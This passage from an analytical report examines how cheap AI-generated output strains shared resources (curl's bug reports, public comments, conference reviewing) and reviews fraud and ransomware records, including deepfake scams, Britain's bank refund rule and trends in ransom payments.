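Another approach is to target the money that spam brings in. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the shops it advertised. In one case, a botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The shop it advertised had registered its web address in Russia, and its page came from a machine in Brazil and its payment page from one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and ten days later a package arrived from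 India.

Spammers could replace most links in this chain cheaply, but not the banks. Three banks handled 95 percent of the sales of drugs, replica goods and software that spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places them in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis. According to Discover magazine, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse payments to known spammers, and pointed to existing restrictions on online gambling. Brand owners later did something similar by buying from such shops and reporting their banks to the card networks, and some sellers lost the ability to take cards. In Herley's terms, this raises the cost of turning a success into money, which matters most when each attempt costs almost nothing. But Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from severe setbacks before.

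Private intermediaries, the second grade of coordination, therefore provided most of the defense against spam. Mail providers, blocklist operators and carriers blocked it daily, while recipients helped by reporting it and governments by prosecuting some spammers. No state had to control the software that writes spam. Providers had good reason to act, because spam fills their servers and drives away their customers. The drawback is the concentration that Buterin regrets. A company that needs to reach Gmail's users has to follow rules nobody voted for almost as if they were law.

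### Bug reports that volunteers cannot ignore

Nobody has the motive to protect the maintainers of free software that a mail provider has to protect its users. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. For years the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, some with invented functions and faked crashes, and someone had to check each one.

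Junk reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026, but then the number of accurate reports rose sharply. In his April 2026 blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15 and 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the junk began, and more of the others described ordinary bugs. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

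In late October, Stenberg's weekly email described about ten new reports a day for several days. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), estimate that each report takes hours to days of work. If each took four hours, a week at that pace would require seven people working full time. In November a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them minor, and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that curl had signed up for the service, and that other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws.

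This flood of reports is partly good news, since each real flaw the team repairs is one less for an intruder to use. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws treats finding and repairing as a single step for the defender. In curl's case, AI has made it much easier to find a possible flaw than to judge whether it is a real vulnerability. Stenberg says that repair is usually quick once the team confirms a flaw, and that AI is still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Intruders can run the same tools and keep whatever works, without having to make that distinction for every result.

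Maintainers can't just ignore the reports, either. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that they are mostly correct, and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter who found it. If curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalog of software flaws, the person who reported it can appeal and someone else will register it.

### Public comments, scientific papers and trust

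US government agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted millions in the names of real people without their consent, and one college student submitted more than seven million under invented names.

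Most of those comments repeated a few templates, which made them fairly easy to spot. Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early one to submit 1,001 distinct comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to distinguish them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew his comments. An agency is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, so a flood of fake ones need not change its decision. But staff still have to read them, and a real objection from one affected family becomes easier to miss.

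Scientific conferences depend on researchers who review one another's papers, usually without pay. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before its 2027 edition, and its public list now shows 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year. If each STOC paper needs three reviews, the 99 program committee members have to write or arrange about 50 reviews each, compared with about 24 for 800 papers.

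Some of these papers are good, since AI also helps capable researchers finish more work. The organizers worry that people can now produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it, and so can't answer questions about it afterward.

Trust is even harder to protect because nobody is in charge of it. In *US adults question whether business emails are real*, Tarre (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults in which 36 percent had wondered whether a message they received was genuine and 14 percent did not trust any email from outside companies. The survey comes from Exclaimer, which sells email software to businesses, and doesn't show how much of the distrust is new. The results fit the fall since 2021 in listeners' ability to recognize real voices. A clinic that has never made a fraudulent call is still harmed when its patients stop answering unknown numbers and miss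 its calls about test results. Once people expect fake images, a politician caught on a genuine video can dismiss it as AI.

### Why each party does so little

Suppose 100,000 companies use a free program, and an overlooked flaw would cost each of them $20 on average, or $2 million in total. A full-time reviewer who would catch the flaw costs $150,000. If the companies split that cost, each would pay $1.50 to avoid a $20 loss. But a company that hired the reviewer alone would spend $150,000 to save $20, and it gets the protection free if others hire one, so many companies contribute nothing. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a warning that AI coding tools are adding review work while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

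The people who cause the flood have the opposite incentive. Someone who sends curl an AI-found bug may gain a reputation or a job offer for a few minutes' work, while the maintainers have to deal with the report. Someone who submits an extra conference paper gains a line on a résumé, while three strangers do the reviewing. Few of these people mean any harm, so punishment is a poor fit. The pattern resembles, at a much smaller scale, Bostrom's "worse global warming", in which many actors each do slight damage that adds up.

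Hardening each target separately fails here for a different reason than against a virus. The clinic and the 100,000 companies could all protect the shared resource at a reasonable price, but none of them benefits enough to pay for it alone.

### Remedies and what they cost honest people

**Proof of work and deposits.** In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed making a sender's computer do a few seconds of calculation for each email. The delay would hardly bother someone writing to a friend, but it would make sending millions of emails impractical. In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated that this wouldn't work, because spammers send from hijacked computers, which would do the calculations for them. A requirement heavy enough to stop spammers would also stop many honest senders. A refundable deposit on each bug report would be harder to evade, but it would turn away a teenager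 who has found a real flaw and has no bank card.

Lowering the reward has a similar effect to charging a fee. curl ended its payments for security reports at the end of January 2026, and the junk reports soon stopped. But accurate reports rose at many other projects too, so better AI models probably explain more of the change than the end of payments does. Honest researchers also lost a source of income.

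**Limits.** The open-source project curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals to change its code, whether or not they use AI. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, allows each author to appear on at most five papers. Its organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received slightly more than 1,600. A limit per person restrains the most prolific authors but does nothing about new ones. It also prevents a professor with six good students from submitting a paper with each.

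**Identity checks.** According to LWN, a news site about free software, the curl project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. An identity check is useful only if getting a new identity takes more money or effort than the abuse is worth. Mail providers come closer to meeting this condition, because a new domain costs money and takes time to build a reputation.

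STOC has gone further by ending anonymous submission and requiring one author to appear in a 20 to 30 minute video about the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and that reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video should expose authors who don't understand their own paper, but it may also hurt good researchers who speak English badly. Named submissions make it easier for reviewers to favor famous authors. Authors can request exceptions but must justify them. Requiring real names on public comments would harm an undocumented worker commenting on a labor rule more than STOC's rules harm authors.

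**Closing access.** In October 2025 arXiv, the main free archive of computer science preprints, stopped accepting computer science survey articles that no journal or conference had reviewed, because AI had made them easy to produce. A student with an excellent survey now has to wait months for peer review before sharing it there.

curl has instead opened part of its process. Since October 26, 2026 it has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to send only the serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that this does not reduce the work per report but may spread it among more people. He admits that it gives intruders slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, at the expense of curl's users. In effect, the users pay for the shortage of reviewers with a little of their own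 security.

AI can take over some of the reviewing. curl uses AI tools to check its code, and STOC permits reviewers to use language models, though reviewers remain responsible for their judgments. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) expects AI to make reviewing faster and better and proposes sorting submissions into separate tracks. AI can't yet reliably judge the bug reports curl receives. If it could judge them as easily as it writes them, the number of reports would matter much less.

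Someone could also pay the maintainers, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund does with public money for widely used free software. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers deal with flaws in the free components they build into their products and share any fixes they write with the maintainers. This public rule of the third grade makes companies that profit from a shared resource help maintain it, while leaving everyone free to use AI to look for flaws.

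### Ostrom on communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people can sometimes preserve a shared resource without state management or private ownership, which economists had long assumed was impossible. For example, farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel shared alpine pastures for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave the official a reason to watch for violations.

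Ostrom also studied communities that failed and compared them with those that succeeded. The arrangements that lasted had clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules that the users could help change. People accountable to the users watched for violations, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses. The communities also had cheap ways to settle disputes, and governments let them organize. Some of the successful cases, such as groundwater users near Los Angeles, relied on courts, and Ostrom did not claim that states are unnecessary.

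STOC meets several of these conditions. Its program committee, drawn from the field, debated and voted on the new rules, and calls them experiments that it will revise. Authors who want a career in the field deal with the same colleagues for decades, so a bad reputation hurts them. These conditions would weaken if most submissions came from outsiders who will never attend another STOC.

curl's position is worse because anyone in the world can send a report, and an offender can return under another name. It resembles a Swiss pasture whose farmers can't recognize the cows or their owners. Maintainers can restore some of the missing boundary by giving more attention to people who have sent useful reports before, but newcomers with real discoveries will then wait longer.

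Everyone relies on public trust in images and calls, and no one can keep strangers from damaging it. The most promising measures copy email authentication. Since 2021, US law has required large phone companies to attach a digital signature to calls that helps verify the caller's number, and some cameras now sign photographs as they take them. A newspaper can use signatures to protect its pictures even if no one controls image generators. But if people learn to distrust every unsigned picture, they will also distrust a witness's video of a police beating, filmed on a cheap phone that can't sign it.

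## Fraud records: cloned voices, deepfakes and who is made to pay

Thefts that use fake calls leave records, because victims report them to the police and banks can trace the payments. These records show how people fare against real criminals, which experiments on volunteers cannot. They also cover the first year of a British rule that requires payment firms to refund most victims.

### From the first call to the cash

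In July 2025 a woman in Dover, Florida, answered a call from a number that resembled her daughter's. A crying voice that sounded like her daughter said she had caused a car accident that injured a pregnant woman. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer asked for $15,000 in cash as bail and told the mother not to tell her bank what it was for. A driver came to collect the money. In a second call, the thieves demanded $30,000 more, saying the unborn baby had died, but this time a grandson and a family friend phoned the real daughter, who was at work. The family told the television station WFLA that the thieves had probably cloned the daughter's voice from online videos, though no published test of the call confirms this.

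The thieves needed more than a familiar voice. The demand for bail gave the mother a reason to hurry, and the warning about the bank kept her from talking to the one outsider who might have asked questions. Because she paid in cash, nobody could reverse the payment. Swindlers used all of these methods before AI could imitate a voice.

The British engineering company Arup lost far more, $25.6 million, in January 2024. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but then joined a video meeting with the officer and other colleagues, all of them fake. The police believe the thieves made the video beforehand from public recordings of the officer, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator.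 A recording can't answer questions, so the thieves ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office. The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so a check after the first one would have saved roughly $24 million.

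### Counting AI in fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the FBI about internet crime, is the first to give separate figures for AI. Victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. That was 2 percent of the roughly one million complaints received that year and 4 percent of the roughly $20.9 billion in losses.

Calls that imitate a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million. Investment scams made up $632 million, or 71 percent of the AI total. Criminals running these scams use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend a fund.

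The true losses from scams that use AI are probably much larger, because the center counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, and many victims don't notice it. In 2025, FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were falling for cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being cheated. Such people are unlikely to know whether AI wrote the messages.

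Scams in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier by email show how large the gap could be. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to them, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million. In the collection of malicious emails described earlier, language models had written about 14 percent of such messages by April 2025. If those messages brought in as much money on average as the others, AI was involved in about $430 million of the losses, 14 times the reported figure.

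Other errors inflate the count. A victim who bought worthless "AI trading software" may mention AI although the thief never used any. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much AI added to the losses, since some of these thieves would have stolen the same money with a human-written script. Because 2025 is the first year with such figures, they can't yet show a trend.

Other police forces count differently or not at all. Hong Kong's police recorded only three frauds involving deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government. They received 2,143 reports of blackmail between January 2025 and May 2026 but keep no figure for how many involved AI. The government's *LCQ11* explains that AI is a tool and not a category of crime. Differences between countries' deepfake totals would therefore mostly reflect how their police count cases.

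### Who can interrupt a scam

Families can agree on a code word, which the FBI has recommended since December 2024, or call back on a number they already have. The evidence for these checks consists of individual cases, like the phone call that saved the Florida family $30,000. In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, asked him which book he had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. These cases show that a check can work against a good imitation. They don't show how often people remember to check, because failures seldom make the news.

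Hong Kong's police also suggest asking the person on a video call to turn their head, and watching for faults in the image. These checks will become less reliable as live imitations improve, but a call-back doesn't depend on spotting the fake.

Companies can require such a call. For example, a second employee might have to phone the person who requested a payment before any money goes to a new account. Arup's thieves would then have had to fool two people, one of whom would have dialed the real officer. The rule has to apply even to secret orders from senior executives, because thieves will claim to have them. No study seems to have compared losses at companies with and without such rules.

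Banks see the payment itself, and there are better records of their defenses. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced this check from 2020, and by late 2024 it covered around 99 percent of transfers on Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The check helps most when a thief poses as someone the victim already meant to pay, such as a builder, and does little for someone who knowingly pays a stranger for a fake investment. Scams in which victims sent the money themselves still cost British consumers £460 million in 2023, when the check already covered about 90 percent of transfers. Losses might have been higher without the check, but it clearly wasn't enough.

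Delays give the victim time to reconsider and the bank time to ask questions. Since October 30, 2024, British firms have been allowed to hold a payment longer when they suspect fraud. Some firms told the evaluators that customers often reconsidered only after specialist staff spoke to them directly. A thief can prepare for that conversation, as the Florida caller did by telling the mother to keep quiet.

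The receiving bank can look for "mule" accounts, which belong to the thief's accomplices or to other people the thief has deceived. One sign is a student's account that takes in £20,000 and is empty an hour later. Finding a mule account can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the bank freeze the account. The following month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank could recall it.

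Recovery usually depends on this kind of speed. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze 58 percent of it. But those cases were fewer than one in 250 complaints, and the frozen money came to about 3 percent of all reported losses.

American phone companies have had to add digital signatures to calls since 2021, but the call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls that year and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals are a crude measure because many of the calls were legitimate, but they show no sharp fall like the one that followed email authentication. As with email, a signature doesn't show that the caller is honest, and criminals can buy their own numbers. They can also avoid the telephone network, as in May 2024, when thieves contacted an employee of another company in Hong Kong on WhatsApp, then used a fake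 video meeting to steal nearly HK$4 million.

### Making both banks pay

British banks first tried a voluntary code. From 2019, those that signed it promised to refund customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money, unless the customer had, for example, ignored warnings. By 2022 the code covered around 90 percent of relevant transactions. In 2023 its members refunded 68 percent of what their customers lost, while firms outside it, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17 percent. Because the code was voluntary, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on which bank they used.

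Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities that are scammed into sending money within Britain by bank transfer. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who was careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The bank that received the stolen money owes the victim's bank half of the refund.

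That last provision made the biggest difference, because receiving banks had generally paid nothing before. Suppose criminals move £10 million of stolen money a year through accounts at one bank, and the bank could stop half of it by spending £1 million on monitoring. Before the rule, that spending would have saved other people's money. Under the rule, if it covers all the thefts, the same spending saves the bank £2.5 million of its own.

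The bank owes the refund whether the thief used a cloned voice or a human actor, so nobody has to establish whether AI was involved. If AI makes scams more successful, the bank loses more money and has more reason to prevent them. But neither of the cases described above would qualify for a refund, even in Britain, because the Florida mother paid in cash and Arup is much too large.

Most victims covered by the rule now get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced it for Faster Payments, reports that firms refunded £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, or 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying scams. But victims' banks recovered only 16 percent of the value of qualifying claims, so thieves keep most of the money and the rule mostly moves the loss from customers to banks.

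### Losses after the rule

The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether the rule had also reduced fraud. The consultants collected monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95 percent of Faster Payments, surveyed the industry and held 25 interviews. They compared April to December 2023, before firms knew the final rule, with the first year after it took effect.

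Losses were about 21 percent lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. Customers lost £116 to fraud for every £1 million they sent, down from £181, so lower use of the system doesn't fully explain the fall. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of lower-value scams such as fake online sales.

The firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size improved the most. The rate fell by between 52 and 94 percent at the five firms where it had been highest. It fell by at most 23 percent at the five where it had been lowest, and at some of those it didn't fall at all. The pattern was similar but less clear among the firms that victims sent money from.

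The firms' responses also fit the incentive. They watched accounts more closely for signs of mules, bought outside tools for scoring customers' risk, and in some cases set up specialist teams. Firms outside the old voluntary code had the most to lose and were more likely to report major new work. One told the consultants that its exposure to refunds had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm's losses were about half what it had forecast.

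Private companies therefore did nearly all the defending, each choosing its own methods, and a public rule gave many of them the reason to do it. Many large banks had already been refunding customers and told the consultants that the rule mainly sped up their existing plans. The rule mattered most for firms that could previously leave the loss with someone else. It did not restrict anyone's access to voice-cloning software.

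### Why the rule cannot take all the credit

The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so there was no similar group without it for comparison. If the regulator had started with a random half of the firms, comparing the two halves would have given a much more reliable estimate of the rule's effect, although thieves might have moved to the firms not yet covered.

Other changes at about the same time could also have reduced fraud. The law on delaying suspicious payments took effect three weeks later, name checks reached more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and another regulator was pressing firms to find mule accounts. But fraud might have grown without the rule, as more people paid online and criminals adopted AI. In that case the 21 percent understates the rule's effect.

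The large falls at the worst firms are the best evidence that the rule mattered, but they have other explanations too. Firms with weak controls had the most room to improve, and some of the fall may be chance, especially at small firms, where a few large scams can make one year look much worse than the next. Chance probably can't explain most of it, since the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much stolen money, relative to their transactions, as the best.

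The data also exclude losses that victims took more than six months to report. The consultants set this limit to make the two periods comparable, and losses reported within it had made up about 80 percent of the value in the earlier period. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so the results are weak evidence about the kind of fraud that accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data. The delay also explains why the banks' trade association reported more claims in 2025. It counts a claim when the bank closes it, and some of those scams began before the rule.

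The Payment Systems Regulator has credited its policy with the whole fall, which is more than the evaluation supports. Frontier Economics calls the rule a key driver but says it cannot measure how much of the fall the rule caused.

### Costs, careless customers and displaced fraud

Preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting to regulators cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Their total spending on refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Subtracting these extra costs from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

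That benefit could disappear if thieves have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, and also prevented £18 million of slow scams that victims have yet to report, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The consultants think the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

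Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also excludes, rose from about £59 million to £153 million. They had been rising since the spring of 2023, before the rule was final, so fraud shifting to payments the rule doesn't cover can explain only part of the increase. The main estimate already includes many of these losses, so fraud on ordinary domestic transfers may have fallen by more than 21 percent.

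Some critics had predicted that customers who expected refunds would stop being careful or would invent scams. Banks refused only about 3 percent of claims by value for carelessness and 0.5 percent because the customer was cheating, but these figures are limited evidence that the critics were wrong. Banks said that carelessness is hard to establish, and a few suspected more cheating than they could prove. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, so its effect on how careful customers are would be clearer if more of them knew about it.

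### Liability in other countries

Other governments have made different choices about which firms to hold responsible, and for what.

| Country | What the law requires | A victim tricked into making a bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving firms split the refund, even if neither broke a rule | Usually gets the money back, up to £85,000 |
| Singapore | Since December 2024, banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they failed in listed duties | Not covered |
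| Australia | A 2025 law makes banks, phone companies and digital platforms in designated sectors act against scams | Can seek compensation if a firm broke its duties |
| United States | Since 1978, banks have had to refund electronic transfers that the customer did not authorize | Generally not covered |

Singapore gives banks and phone companies specific duties. For instance, a bank must wait 12 hours before allowing risky transactions from a newly activated login device, and phone companies must block texts from unregistered senders. If the bank failed in its duties, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays, and if neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The rule is predictable, but it gives a bank that has met its duties no further financial reason to look for new tricks. British banks do have that reason, because they pay no matter how hard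 they tried to prevent the fraud.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have also been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for up to 30 days at a time if that person is about to pay a scammer and won't be dissuaded. This could save a victim who doesn't heed warnings, but it lets the state overrule adults about their own money.

Australia's approach covers companies that the British refund rule leaves out. Many scams begin with an advertisement or message on a social network, long before any bank is involved. British platforms and phone companies owe nothing under the refund rule, and some of those Frontier Economics consulted thought the rule may therefore miss the firms best placed to stop scams early. But an Australian victim has to show that a company broke its duties, which is harder than showing that they lost money.

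In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects people when a thief uses their password, but not when a cloned voice persuades them to send the money themselves. Since 2023, banks in the Zelle payment network have refunded some victims of impostors under the network's own rules, much as British banks once did under their code.

Nobody has compared the four systems with matching data, but an older comparison of American and British banks supports making banks liable. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes how American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually blame the customer. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints grew careless. This evidence is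 only suggestive, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

Liability can work for fraud because the losses are mostly separate and small enough for a bank to refund, but it also requires a solvent firm somewhere along the money's path. Cryptocurrency was involved in about $659 million of the $893 million that Americans reported losing in AI-related crimes. A US copy of the British rule, with the same exclusions, would probably leave out much of that money.

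## Ransomware records: victims' own defenses against police and state action

British banks usually have to refund customers who are tricked into transferring money to thieves. No such rule helps a company whose files criminals have encrypted, so the company depends on its own precautions and on state action against the criminals. Ransom payments have fallen since 2023, and either kind of defense could explain why.

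### How a ransom attack makes money

Several criminals usually share the work of a ransomware attack. An initial access broker finds a way into a company's network, often a stolen password, and sells it. The buyer, called an affiliate, enters the network, copies valuable files and encrypts the originals so that the company can't use them. Affiliates rent the encryption software from a group that takes a share of each ransom. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes this arrangement at LockBit, one of the largest groups, which had more than 190 affiliates according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. These groups also run "leak sites", where they name victims and threaten to publish the stolen files when a countdown ends. Some groups now skip the encryption and rely on that threat alone.

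| Step | What the target can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| A broker sells access | Use two-factor login, install updates | Police seize the tools that steal passwords |
| An affiliate rents software and servers | Nothing | Police seize servers, and governments sanction the firms that host them |
| The affiliate steals data | Limit what each account can open, delete old records | Little, once a copy has left the network |
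| The affiliate encrypts files | Restore them from offline backups | Police release decryption keys |
| The victim pays in cryptocurrency | Refuse | The state bans payment, and exchanges freeze the money |

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The firm that supplied the figures attributes the fall partly to automation and AI-assisted tools. Suppose an affiliate keeps $48,000 of a $60,000 ransom, and one purchase in ten leads to an extortion attempt. To cover the cost of access, about 30 percent of extorted victims would have to pay at the 2023 price, but only 9 percent at the 2026 price. The calculation leaves out the cost of the affiliate's labor, which AI is also lowering, as in the Jadepuffer attack.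 Victims therefore have to refuse much more often than before to make the business unprofitable.

### Counting payments and refusals

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, adds up the money that reaches wallets it has linked to ransomware gangs. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, counts payments in the suspicious transaction reports it receives from banks and other financial firms. Its count, published in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), includes some attempted payments and misses any that nobody reported. The shares of victims who paid are Chainalysis's estimates, and the earlier ones appear in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

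| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Payments reported to FinCEN | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.2 billion | About $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | Not yet published | About 28% |

The small drop in 2025 will probably disappear, because investigators keep finding payments for a year or more. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it. A similar revision would bring 2025 to about $900 million, slightly above the revised 2024 total. Chainalysis also raised its first total for 2022 by 24 percent, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The fall between 2023 and 2024 is more certain because it appears under two different methods.

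The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. But FinCEN's median for 2024 was $155,257, probably because banks rarely notice the small sums that individuals and tiny firms pay. A median depends heavily on how many small payments are counted, and the 2025 count may still be missing some. Adding them should also raise the share of victims who paid, so the fall from 64 to 28 percent in a single year looks too steep.

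The number of victims on leak sites rose by 50 percent in 2025, but that doesn't mean attacks rose by half, because gangs list mostly the victims who refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies in each of two years, and 400 pay in the first year but only 100 in the second. The lists would grow from 600 names to 900 with no increase in attacks. Gangs also repeat old victims and copy names from one another's sites.

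Other estimates of the share who pay range from about 15 to 58 percent. The lowest come from Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond and negotiate. Its clients paid in 23 percent of cases in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the rate fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15 percent paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. In the third quarter, victims paid in slightly more than 20 percent of such cases.

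Surveys find that far more victims pay. The security company Proofpoint put the share at 54 percent worldwide and 58 percent in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Sophos (2026), another security company, surveyed 2,158 organizations that had suffered an attack and found that 48 percent of those with encrypted data paid.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different victims. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of the attacks in the Sophos survey, and 48 percent of those victims paid a ransom. If nobody else paid, about 27 percent of all victims in the survey did. That is close to Chainalysis's figure, although the two samples differ. Coveware's clients have professional negotiators, who often advise against paying, while a small company without such help may pay quickly and tell nobody.

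The ransom sizes Coveware reports vary too much from quarter to quarter to establish a trend. The median payment was $140,000 in the third quarter of 2025, $325,000 in the fourth, $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and $400,000 in the third. A few law firms that paid to keep clients' secrets private greatly raised one quarter's average.

### Backups and the decision to refuse

A company that keeps a recent copy of its files offline can rebuild its systems without paying for the decryption key. A study of several hundred Dutch attacks, led by police researcher Tom Meurs, found that victims who could restore from backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. In a 2024 Sophos survey, 36 percent of victims whose backups survived paid, compared with 67 percent of those whose backups the attackers had damaged. Attackers had tried to reach the backups in nearly every case, so a copy connected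 to the same network offers little protection.

Neither comparison proves that backups account for the whole difference. A company that tests its backups probably also notices intruders sooner, and may have more staff to rebuild its systems. Size matters too. In the 2026 survey, 34 percent of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Many insurers now require backups and two-factor login before they sell coverage, which pushes some companies to take precautions they had neglected. But insured companies differ from uninsured ones in many other ways, so the effect of these requirements is also hard to isolate.

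Backups can't explain why victims of pure data theft stopped paying, because those victims still had their files. The best evidence on them comes from the campaigns of the gang CL0P, which has repeatedly found a flaw in widely used business software, copied data from every customer it could reach, and demanded payment from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid.

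| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |

The share of victims who paid fell to 2.5 percent in the MOVEit campaign, but that was still between 50 and 75 organizations, about twice as many as in either earlier campaign. CL0P made up for the refusals by reaching more victims, which is possible when each attack takes few resources.

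The stolen Cleo data was not very sensitive, so its owners could easily refuse to pay. But in its next campaign, in 2025, CL0P took sensitive business records from customers of Oracle software, who often couldn't tell what had been stolen. According to Coveware, payment rates in such conditions would have been high in 2021, but this time few victims even replied. Coveware thinks companies had learned that payment would not excuse them from notifying regulators, would hardly reduce the risk of lawsuits, and would not guarantee that the thieves deleted the data.

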